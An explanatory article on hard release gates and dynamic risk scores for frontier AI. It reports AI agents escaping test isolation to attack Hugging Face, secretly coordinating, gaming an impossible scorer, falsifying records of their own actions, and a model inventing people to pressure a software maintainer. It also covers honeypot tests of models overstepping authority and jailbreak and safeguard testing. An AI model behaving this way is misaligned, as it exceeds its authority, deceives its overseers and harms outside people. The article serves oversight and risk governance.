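# Hard technical checkpoints and dynamic risk scores for AI models

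## What are hard checkpoints and dynamic risk scores?

A hard technical checkpoint is a point in an AI model's development or release that the model may pass only if it meets stated, measured conditions. A dynamic risk score is an estimate of how dangerous a model is in use, which the people responsible for it revise as evidence arrives. Companies, governments and researchers have developed both ideas mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and find weaknesses in computer networks. The checkpoint determines whether people may use such a model, and the score then guides how widely and with which tools they may use it, and whether they may continue.

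Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Calling a hard checkpoint a "gate" avoids confusing the two meanings.

### Gates and advisory reviews

A gate needs a measurement, a threshold at which the gate closes, and a rule that nobody can waive informally. An advisory review may use the same test, but the person who receives the result is still free to go ahead.

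*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, collects examples from twelve companies. Under the OpenAI policy it quotes, an internal safety group can find that a model's safeguards are too weak and recommend better ones. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, so the review is advisory. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a numerical limit. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. If an executive can still release a model that answers 1 in 15, this limit is also advisory rather than a hard checkpoint.

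A gate also prevents good results, such as speed or helpfulness, from making up for a dangerous failure, as they could in an average over all the tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, separates mandatory release gates from diagnostic metrics, which developers use for debugging. It suggests first capping catastrophic events and rule violations, for example at fewer than 0.1 per cent catastrophic outcomes on a set of high-risk scenarios, and only then improving speed, cost and success rate within those caps.

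### What makes a model risky

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and assessing the risk means asking how probable and how severe that harm is. For example, a model's ability to write working malware is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often people use that ability in attacks and how much damage those attacks do.

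Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write this as an expected value:

$$R = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,L(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for each possible outcome, $p(\omega)$ for its probability and $L(\omega)$ for the size of the harm. An outcome that would cost a billion dollars and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year adds a million dollars to the sum. A thousand certain frauds at a thousand dollars each add the same amount, though few regulators would treat the two alike. A single total can also mislead because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns, quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

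The probabilities in the formula do not belong to the model alone. Khlaaf argued that nobody can sensibly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first defining the conditions in which it will operate, because the possible applications are too many. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point about capabilities, treating them as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves. For an AI model, four things drive the result:

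- Capability is what the model can do when testers make it try its best.
- Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use, without anyone pushing it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ties the term to real deployment conditions, with real users' prompts and the usual safety mechanisms in place.
- Safeguards are the measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters against misuse, limits on access, and security against theft.
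- Exposure is how many people and systems the model reaches, and with which tools and permissions.

A hypothetical coding model, Model A, serves 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them is for help with a cyberattack, or 1,000 a day. If Model A's safeguards stop 99% of these, 10 receive a useful answer, compared with 100 if the safeguards stop only 90%. Capability determines how much those answers would help an attacker. Propensity matters most in the other 9,999,000 requests, where nobody asked for anything harmful but the model might do damage unprompted, for instance by deleting a user's files.

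Suppose Model A at first only returns code as text, which a person must copy and run. The company then connects it to a terminal so that it can run commands itself. The model's weights and earlier test results are the same, but a bad command can now alter a machine before anyone has read it.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models left their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) attributes the failure to the set-up, because OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the exercise and the network isolation was weaker than assumed for the test. Lorica concludes that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than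 a stronger one that is tightly restricted. The incident only partly supports this conclusion. The models involved were very capable, and safeguards and exposure both differed from normal use, so it is hard to say how much network access alone contributed. The incident does show that a judgement about a model's risk can fail because of a wrong assumption about its surroundings.

A one-time risk category, such as "medium" or "high", which a developer assigns before release, describes the model as tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, notes that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. A risk score is dynamic if it is revised whenever any of the four drivers changes, and it need not be a number. According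 to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates expressed as words such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of probability against impact, or a probability distribution.

### Why each device needs the other

A gate can take effect before anyone is harmed, but it relies on tests, which predict real behaviour imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation gap. In one study it cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a gate that relied on those benchmarks would have treated the two alike.

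*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes pre-release testing as occasional, while users, environments and attackers' tactics keep changing after release. It cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into working AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. Pre-release tests could not have recorded those attacks, although they might have found the weaknesses behind some of them.

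A score can draw on this kind of evidence, but the evidence accumulates only while people are already exposed. If Model A's developer recalculates its score once a week, 7,000 requests for help with cyberattacks arrive before the first revision. If the safeguards stop 99 in 100, about 70 requests succeed. If they stop only 90 in 100, about 700 succeed before the developer learns of the problem. Recalculating every hour would shorten the delay, but each hour would provide less data, and that data would be noisier.

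The score also depends on someone gathering the data. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a survey finding that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9 per cent of small firms, actively monitor their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. When a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can do little about a rising score because it cannot recall the copies. The checkpoint before publication is its last chance to withhold the model. Hospitals or banks may still use the score as a warning to strengthen their defences.

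### The joined loop

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 2023) summarised a proposal that already contained most of the steps: assess a model, use the result to decide whether and how to release it, watch for new information, then reassess it and update the safeguards.

The developer first has specialists push Model A to carry out cyberattacks as well as it can and separately measure how often its safeguards hold. The gate compares both results with pass marks that the developer set beforehand. If Model A fails, the developer withholds it while engineers strengthen the safeguards, then tests it again. A gate can also wrongly hold back a model that was safe enough, denying its benefits to everyone who would have used it.

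A model that passes a checkpoint can still be released with conditions, such as approved customers only, no terminal access and an approval that expires after three months. Google took a similar middle course on 30 September 2026, when it limited the release of its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and withheld it from the general public, as reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

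The next step is observation. Ziosi and colleagues sort the useful information into where customers have built the model in, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and harms follow. For Model A, the most relevant quantity is the number of attack requests that get past the safeguards, but this is hard to count. Ten a day among 10 million requests is one in a million, and the filter doesn't flag the ones it misses. The developer therefore needs risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a risk it cannot measure directly. One candidate is the share of daily trial attacks by its own staff that get past the safeguards.

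The developer calculates the score from the indicators and compares it with an action level, the value at which the developer must carry out a response decided in advance. If the action level is 30 successful attack requests a day and the estimate rises from 10 to 60, the developer must restrict Model A at once, perhaps by suspending new accounts, and send it back to the gate for new tests. Connecting Model A to a terminal would also send it back, even if the score had not changed, because the earlier tests did not cover that configuration.

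*SAGE* (2026), a proposed control system for high-impact generative AI, turns much of this into software. Each release carries a signed file that lists the exact model, its tools, its risk limits, the approvers and an expiry date. The system admits the model only if every condition holds, including

$$\bar{q}_d \leq \beta_d$$

for every domain $d$, where $\bar{q}_d$ is the bound on risk in that domain and $\beta_d$ is the limit. Any failure leaves the model offline. A material change cancels the admission and requires new tests and new signatures, and monitoring after release can lead to restriction or a return to an earlier version. The design removes a good deal of room for informal waivers. It does not remove judgement, since someone must still choose the limits and estimate the risks.

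### Origins and present state

Hard checkpoints and dynamic risk scores both have precedents in computer security. Since 2005, security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Severity ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, so a later system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days and updates it daily. For AI models, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and twelve companies had published them by December 2025. The NTIA, a US government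 agency, also sketched a grid in which the available responses depend on risk indicators.

No complete system joining hard checkpoints to dynamic risk scores is known to be in force. The EU's Code of Practice has many of the parts. Its signatories undertake to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to monitor it after release. But the company makes that judgement, and the Code gives little specific guidance on how to express the risk. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, allows monitoring after release to reopen the safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no formal mechanism in that policy, though, for feeding newly discovered risks back into the company's risk models. Banerjee and Raju propose a framework that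 would estimate, monitor and regulate risk together. They know of no existing probabilistic framework that does all three for the separate components of a deployed system.

Governments have not filled the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that the country lacks, among other things, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or reporting incidents.

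## What do release gates measure?

Before a model passes a release gate, its developer can collect evidence on the model's capabilities, safeguards and propensities, and on the security of its weights. Weight security matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer chooses how much to expose the model, so exposure is usually a condition of release rather than a test result.

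### Dangerous capabilities

A capability test gives the model a task that would help someone do serious harm, and records how often it succeeds. In cybersecurity, the smallest tasks involve a single software flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-day flaws, which the software's makers did not yet know about. Such scores are a proxy for how easily an attacker with the model could break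 into software that people use.

A single average can hide differences between skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The average of the three scores rises from about 77% to 84%, even though evasion hardly changed. Astra also got the maximum score on two of the tests, so they could not show any improvement in the next model.

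A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must break into a simulated network from start to finish. It comes closer to a real attack because the model has to find its own route and link many steps. The result is the share of runs that reach the goal, usually with the time and cost of each run. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

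Biological tests have to use more distant substitutes because testers can't let volunteers build a weapon. One of these is the uplift trial, which compares participants who have only the internet with participants who also have the model. In 2025, Anthropic ran such a trial for its Claude Opus 4 model, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This ratio is a loose proxy for how much more likely an amateur with the model would be to succeed in a real attempt, because a plan that scores well may still fail in a laboratory.

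Automated AI research is harder still to test, because the danger lies in how fast the whole field would move. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two alternative conditions. The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could run at twice its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year:

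$$3 \times 3 = 9 \ \text{(ordinary year)}, \qquad 9^2 = 81 \ \text{(year at double the rate)}$$

Making every researcher twice as productive would therefore not be enough by itself, since twice the input need not give twice the progress.

Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to settle how it applies when AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, because two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, since the observed rate has not risen and the two effects might continue to cancel out. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

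Even a numerical threshold can leave well-informed people unsure whether a model has reached it. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's trajectory and the second a single model. Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

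### Safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how often a model and its filters resist attempts to get round them. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

That percentage is used to estimate the chance that a real attacker fails, but a high refusal rate is weak evidence if the testers know only old attacks. Anthropic has tried to measure the testers as well. It already paid outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as much as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated attack system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April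 and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Unlike a refusal rate, this comparison indicates whether the company is likely to find a hole before an attacker does, but it covers only the filters for biological weapons.

A safeguard test also needs to measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Suppose Model A receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for help with cyberattacks. If its filter blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it stops 990 attackers' requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones every day. OpenAI warned that its checks for Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

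### Propensity

A propensity test puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and checks whether it does. One common design is a honeypot, a planted opportunity that looks real to the model. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation running at the time and planted targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. A model could attack those targets instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

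In a second test, OpenAI gave the model ordinary office work and had an automatic reviewer reject one of its commands. The model could then stop or look for a safer way. OpenAI counted it as a failure if the model instead retried something similar or exploited a badly configured setting to get past the reviewer. Astra never tried to get past the reviewer.

Both results are proxies for how often the model would overstep its authority in real work. A count of zero does not show that the true rate is zero, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even so, the fall from 56% to zero on the same planted targets is a large change. Propensity evidence can also close a gate early. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend and can block it before the company's own staff use it.

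Anthropic assesses propensity more by argument than by score. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case into claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Readers can challenge each claim separately, and the report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But the output is a phrase such as "somewhat likely", which a developer cannot compare with a pass mark in the way it can compare 56% with zero.

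### Security of the weights

Nobody can stage enough real thefts to measure the chance that someone steals a model. Security teams instead list the controls in place, attack them in exercises, and judge which class of intruder the whole system would probably stop. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels this way. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 against most ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking groups. The result is a level on a ranked scale, used as a substitute for the probability of theft.

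Companies also decide which thieves their security standards should cover. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard it then applied to its strongest models. It argued that the main danger from biological misuse came from many users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. This argument is reasonable for that threat, but it would be a poor one for a model whose theft by a single hostile state would be catastrophic.

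Weak security also undermines the other test results. Model A's safeguards may stop 99% of attack requests, but that figure applies only to copies that run behind the developer's filters.

### Three decision rules

A gate needs a rule for turning these results into a decision, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the results.

A single-failure rule, such as SAGE's, blocks a model that misses even one pass mark. If one of the tests measures dangerous capability, the rule blocks every highly capable model, however well protected it is.

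A safeguards rule avoids this by making the required protection depend on the model's capabilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold. The company could also deploy a model above the threshold if it had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones.

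An inability rule clears a model because it fails a task that any dangerous model would pass. Passing the task does not establish that a model is dangerous. The rule saves testing effort, since a clear failure makes the other tests less urgent. It depends on the testers having tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, and on the task being one that a model must be able to do to cause harm.

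Suppose Model A breaks into a weakly defended practice network in 6 of 10 runs, where the pass mark allows at most 2. It never breaks into a hardened network in 10 runs. It meets the pass marks for propensity and for security of the weights. To pass, its safeguards must stop at least 98% of trial attacks. The table shows the decision if they stop 99% or 90%.

| Decision rule | Safeguards stop 99% | Safeguards stop 90% |
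|---|---|---|
| Single failure blocks | Blocked | Blocked |
| High capability needs strong safeguards | Allowed | Blocked |
| Cleared by failing on the hardened network | Allowed | Allowed |

The single-failure rule blocks Model A in both cases because the model succeeded 6 times on the weak network. The inability rule ignores the safeguards, which is a problem because a model that fails on the hardened network can still harm the many real organisations with weak networks. If the developer had chosen the weak network as the clearing task, the inability rule would not have cleared Model A.

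This mistake is easy to make with real tests. A gate that cleared models for failing Zero Energy would have cleared GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt but was among the models that broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July.

### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic sets four thresholds, and three of them are descriptions in words:

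- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model could let a well-funded team develop a novel weapon of this kind when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- An organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and it is plausible that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

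Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, only the one for automated research has a numerical test, which uses a factor of five and a doubled rate of progress. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, so a model that reached OpenAI's highest cyber level would not cross any of them for that reason alone.

Anthropic's safety policy used to contain more numbers. The first version set a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger level, and reserved 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities. The company dropped both in October 2024, arguing that methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This has some merit, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or block a harmless model. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that one developer's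 idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. The policy separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following unilaterally. For novel weapons, for example, the recommendation implies security at roughly RAND's level 4, while Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. A model that crosses the research threshold triggers an outside review if the published risk report has significant redactions. It can also trigger a delay in certain cases that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, so most of the policy is an advisory review in the sense used here.

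OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs, before deployment, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and nearly all the definitions use words rather than numbers. The exception is part of the Critical level for self-improvement, which a model meets if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

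OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The framework does not quantify "many" or "hardened." Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied the existing levels to the models it released that autumn.

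Google DeepMind's scheme, set out in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. In the previous version, a model reached the cyber level if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", a phrase that again leaves the scale to judgement. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described applying safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and a tougher security standard called Level 2+, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

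### The "Critical" rating of Astra

Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's top level, shows how these verbal thresholds work in practice. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could no longer rule out Critical capability. The model had become too capable for its failures on an inability test to reassure anyone. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

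The decisive evidence came from specialists working with the model, not from the benchmark scores. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. People could disagree about whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. Irregular found that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The findings may differ because the testers chose different targets or gave the model different amounts of help and time. A company that wanted a lower rating could have defended it on Irregular's evidence alone.

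The AI Security Institute's later result bears more directly on the second condition, which concerns complete attacks from a broad goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberately planted weakness.

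| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support the Critical rating of both Astra models. The results in the table have limitations, however. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is right for a capability test, because the gate measures safeguards separately. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because evasion was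 the one skill on which Irregular saw almost no progress, and an unwatched network hardly tests it.

The framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened network isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. But the threshold was not the only reason for the two-week pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident, an accident that had already shown what was wrong.

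OpenAI then released Astra under what amounts to a safeguards rule. It judged that better refusals, misuse filters and a monitor able to halt unauthorised actions had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A strict single-failure rule with a limit on cyber capability would have kept Astra from everyone, including defenders. The framework doesn't set a number for "sufficiently", so outsiders can check that 91.5% is better than 59% but not whether it is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when it was released in November.

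### Red and yellow lines

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If the model falls between the two lines, the developer needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. A model's zone depends on its capabilities, where people will use it and who might misuse it, so models with the same capabilities can fall in different zones.

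The laboratory tested recent models in seven areas and found none beyond a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at changing people's views. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were also in the yellow zone for self-replication and strategic deception. For biological and chemical dangers, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling to make a firmer claim.

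The yellow line is useful because developers can act on it before the situation becomes intolerable. The cyber finding, however, describes models from mid-2025 and should not be applied to a model that can solve Zero Energy. A later edition, from February 2026, focuses on five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks. It adds harder cyber scenarios, tests of how agents change as they gain experience, and methods for reducing the risks it identifies.

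### How complete are the frameworks?

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from practice in established safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a rival had already written down. The remaining marks required practices that no company had adopted.

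The grades apply to written frameworks, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and Google's version 3.1, so the ranking is out of date, but the main gaps are still recognisable in the current versions. SaferAI found that companies generally lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks and did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. They also did not state a quantitative risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm they would accept, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. With such a figure, OpenAI could have worked out how many jailbreaks Astra's safeguards needed to stop, and outsiders could have disputed the calculation.

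## At which points in a model's life should gates stand?

Placing a gate later provides more evidence for the decision but leaves less harm to prevent. At the start of training, nearly all the harm is still avoidable, but nobody can test the model yet. By general release, the developer has plenty of test results, but its staff may have been using the model for months, and some harm may already have happened.

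| Position of the gate | Harm it can still prevent | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Theft of the finished weights, and damage the model does while in training | Forecasts, results from earlier models, security audits |
| First internal use | Attacks by the model's own agents, and a flawed model helping to build its successor | Days or weeks of tests on saved versions |
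| Limited release | Misuse and accidents among a few known customers | Longer tests and a record of internal use |
| General release | Misuse by anyone with an account or a copy | All of this, and a record of use by selected customers |
| Material change | Harm from a configuration that nobody has tested | Records of everyday use and incidents |

### Before training starts

A gate at the start of a training run has to be a test of the developer, because the model doesn't exist yet. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights can pose an unacceptable risk, since someone could steal them. The developer can check in advance whether its security would stop the thieves the finished model would attract, and whether it can isolate and monitor the model during training. It can also forecast the model's capabilities, which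 METR wanted developers to get better at.

Forecasts can be wrong, so one decision at the start of training is not enough. Suppose Model A's developer expects the successor to stay below its limit for cyberattacks and begins training with ordinary security. If a saved version exceeds the limit halfway through, the developer should pause the run until stronger security is in place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. According to the statement Stanton (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, no incident had prompted the delay. A delay until January is weaker than a gate, which would block the run until security reached a stated level, however long that took.

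### Before internal use

In July 2026, models being tested twice attacked people and systems outside the test. Both cases suggest that a gate before public release comes too late to prevent some harms.

On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own, to solve hacking tasks. It had meant to keep them apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 discovered a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks made impossible by errors in the test and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined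 in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The direct damage was small. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a gate before public release would never have examined it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the final version shortly before release.

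The other case came from a government laboratory, Britain's AI Security Institute. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a routine cyber test there took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the actions occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which involved seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing it.

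The model might be excused if it thought the people were part of the simulation. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned this way, but it gave invalid grounds for the belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

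Neither incident shows how often a model would do this in ordinary work, because the testers had switched off safeguards and the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The incidents also complicate the case for a gate before internal use, since both happened during the testing that such a gate would rely on for evidence. Mythos 5 had already passed a kind of gate, as Anthropic was offering it to invited customers.

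The tests themselves should count as a use of the model, with their own conditions. Before the first agent starts, the developer would have to show that the network is closed, that someone is watching the run live, and that the tasks can be solved. The institute has since adopted similar measures. They would probably also have helped at Anthropic, whose *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

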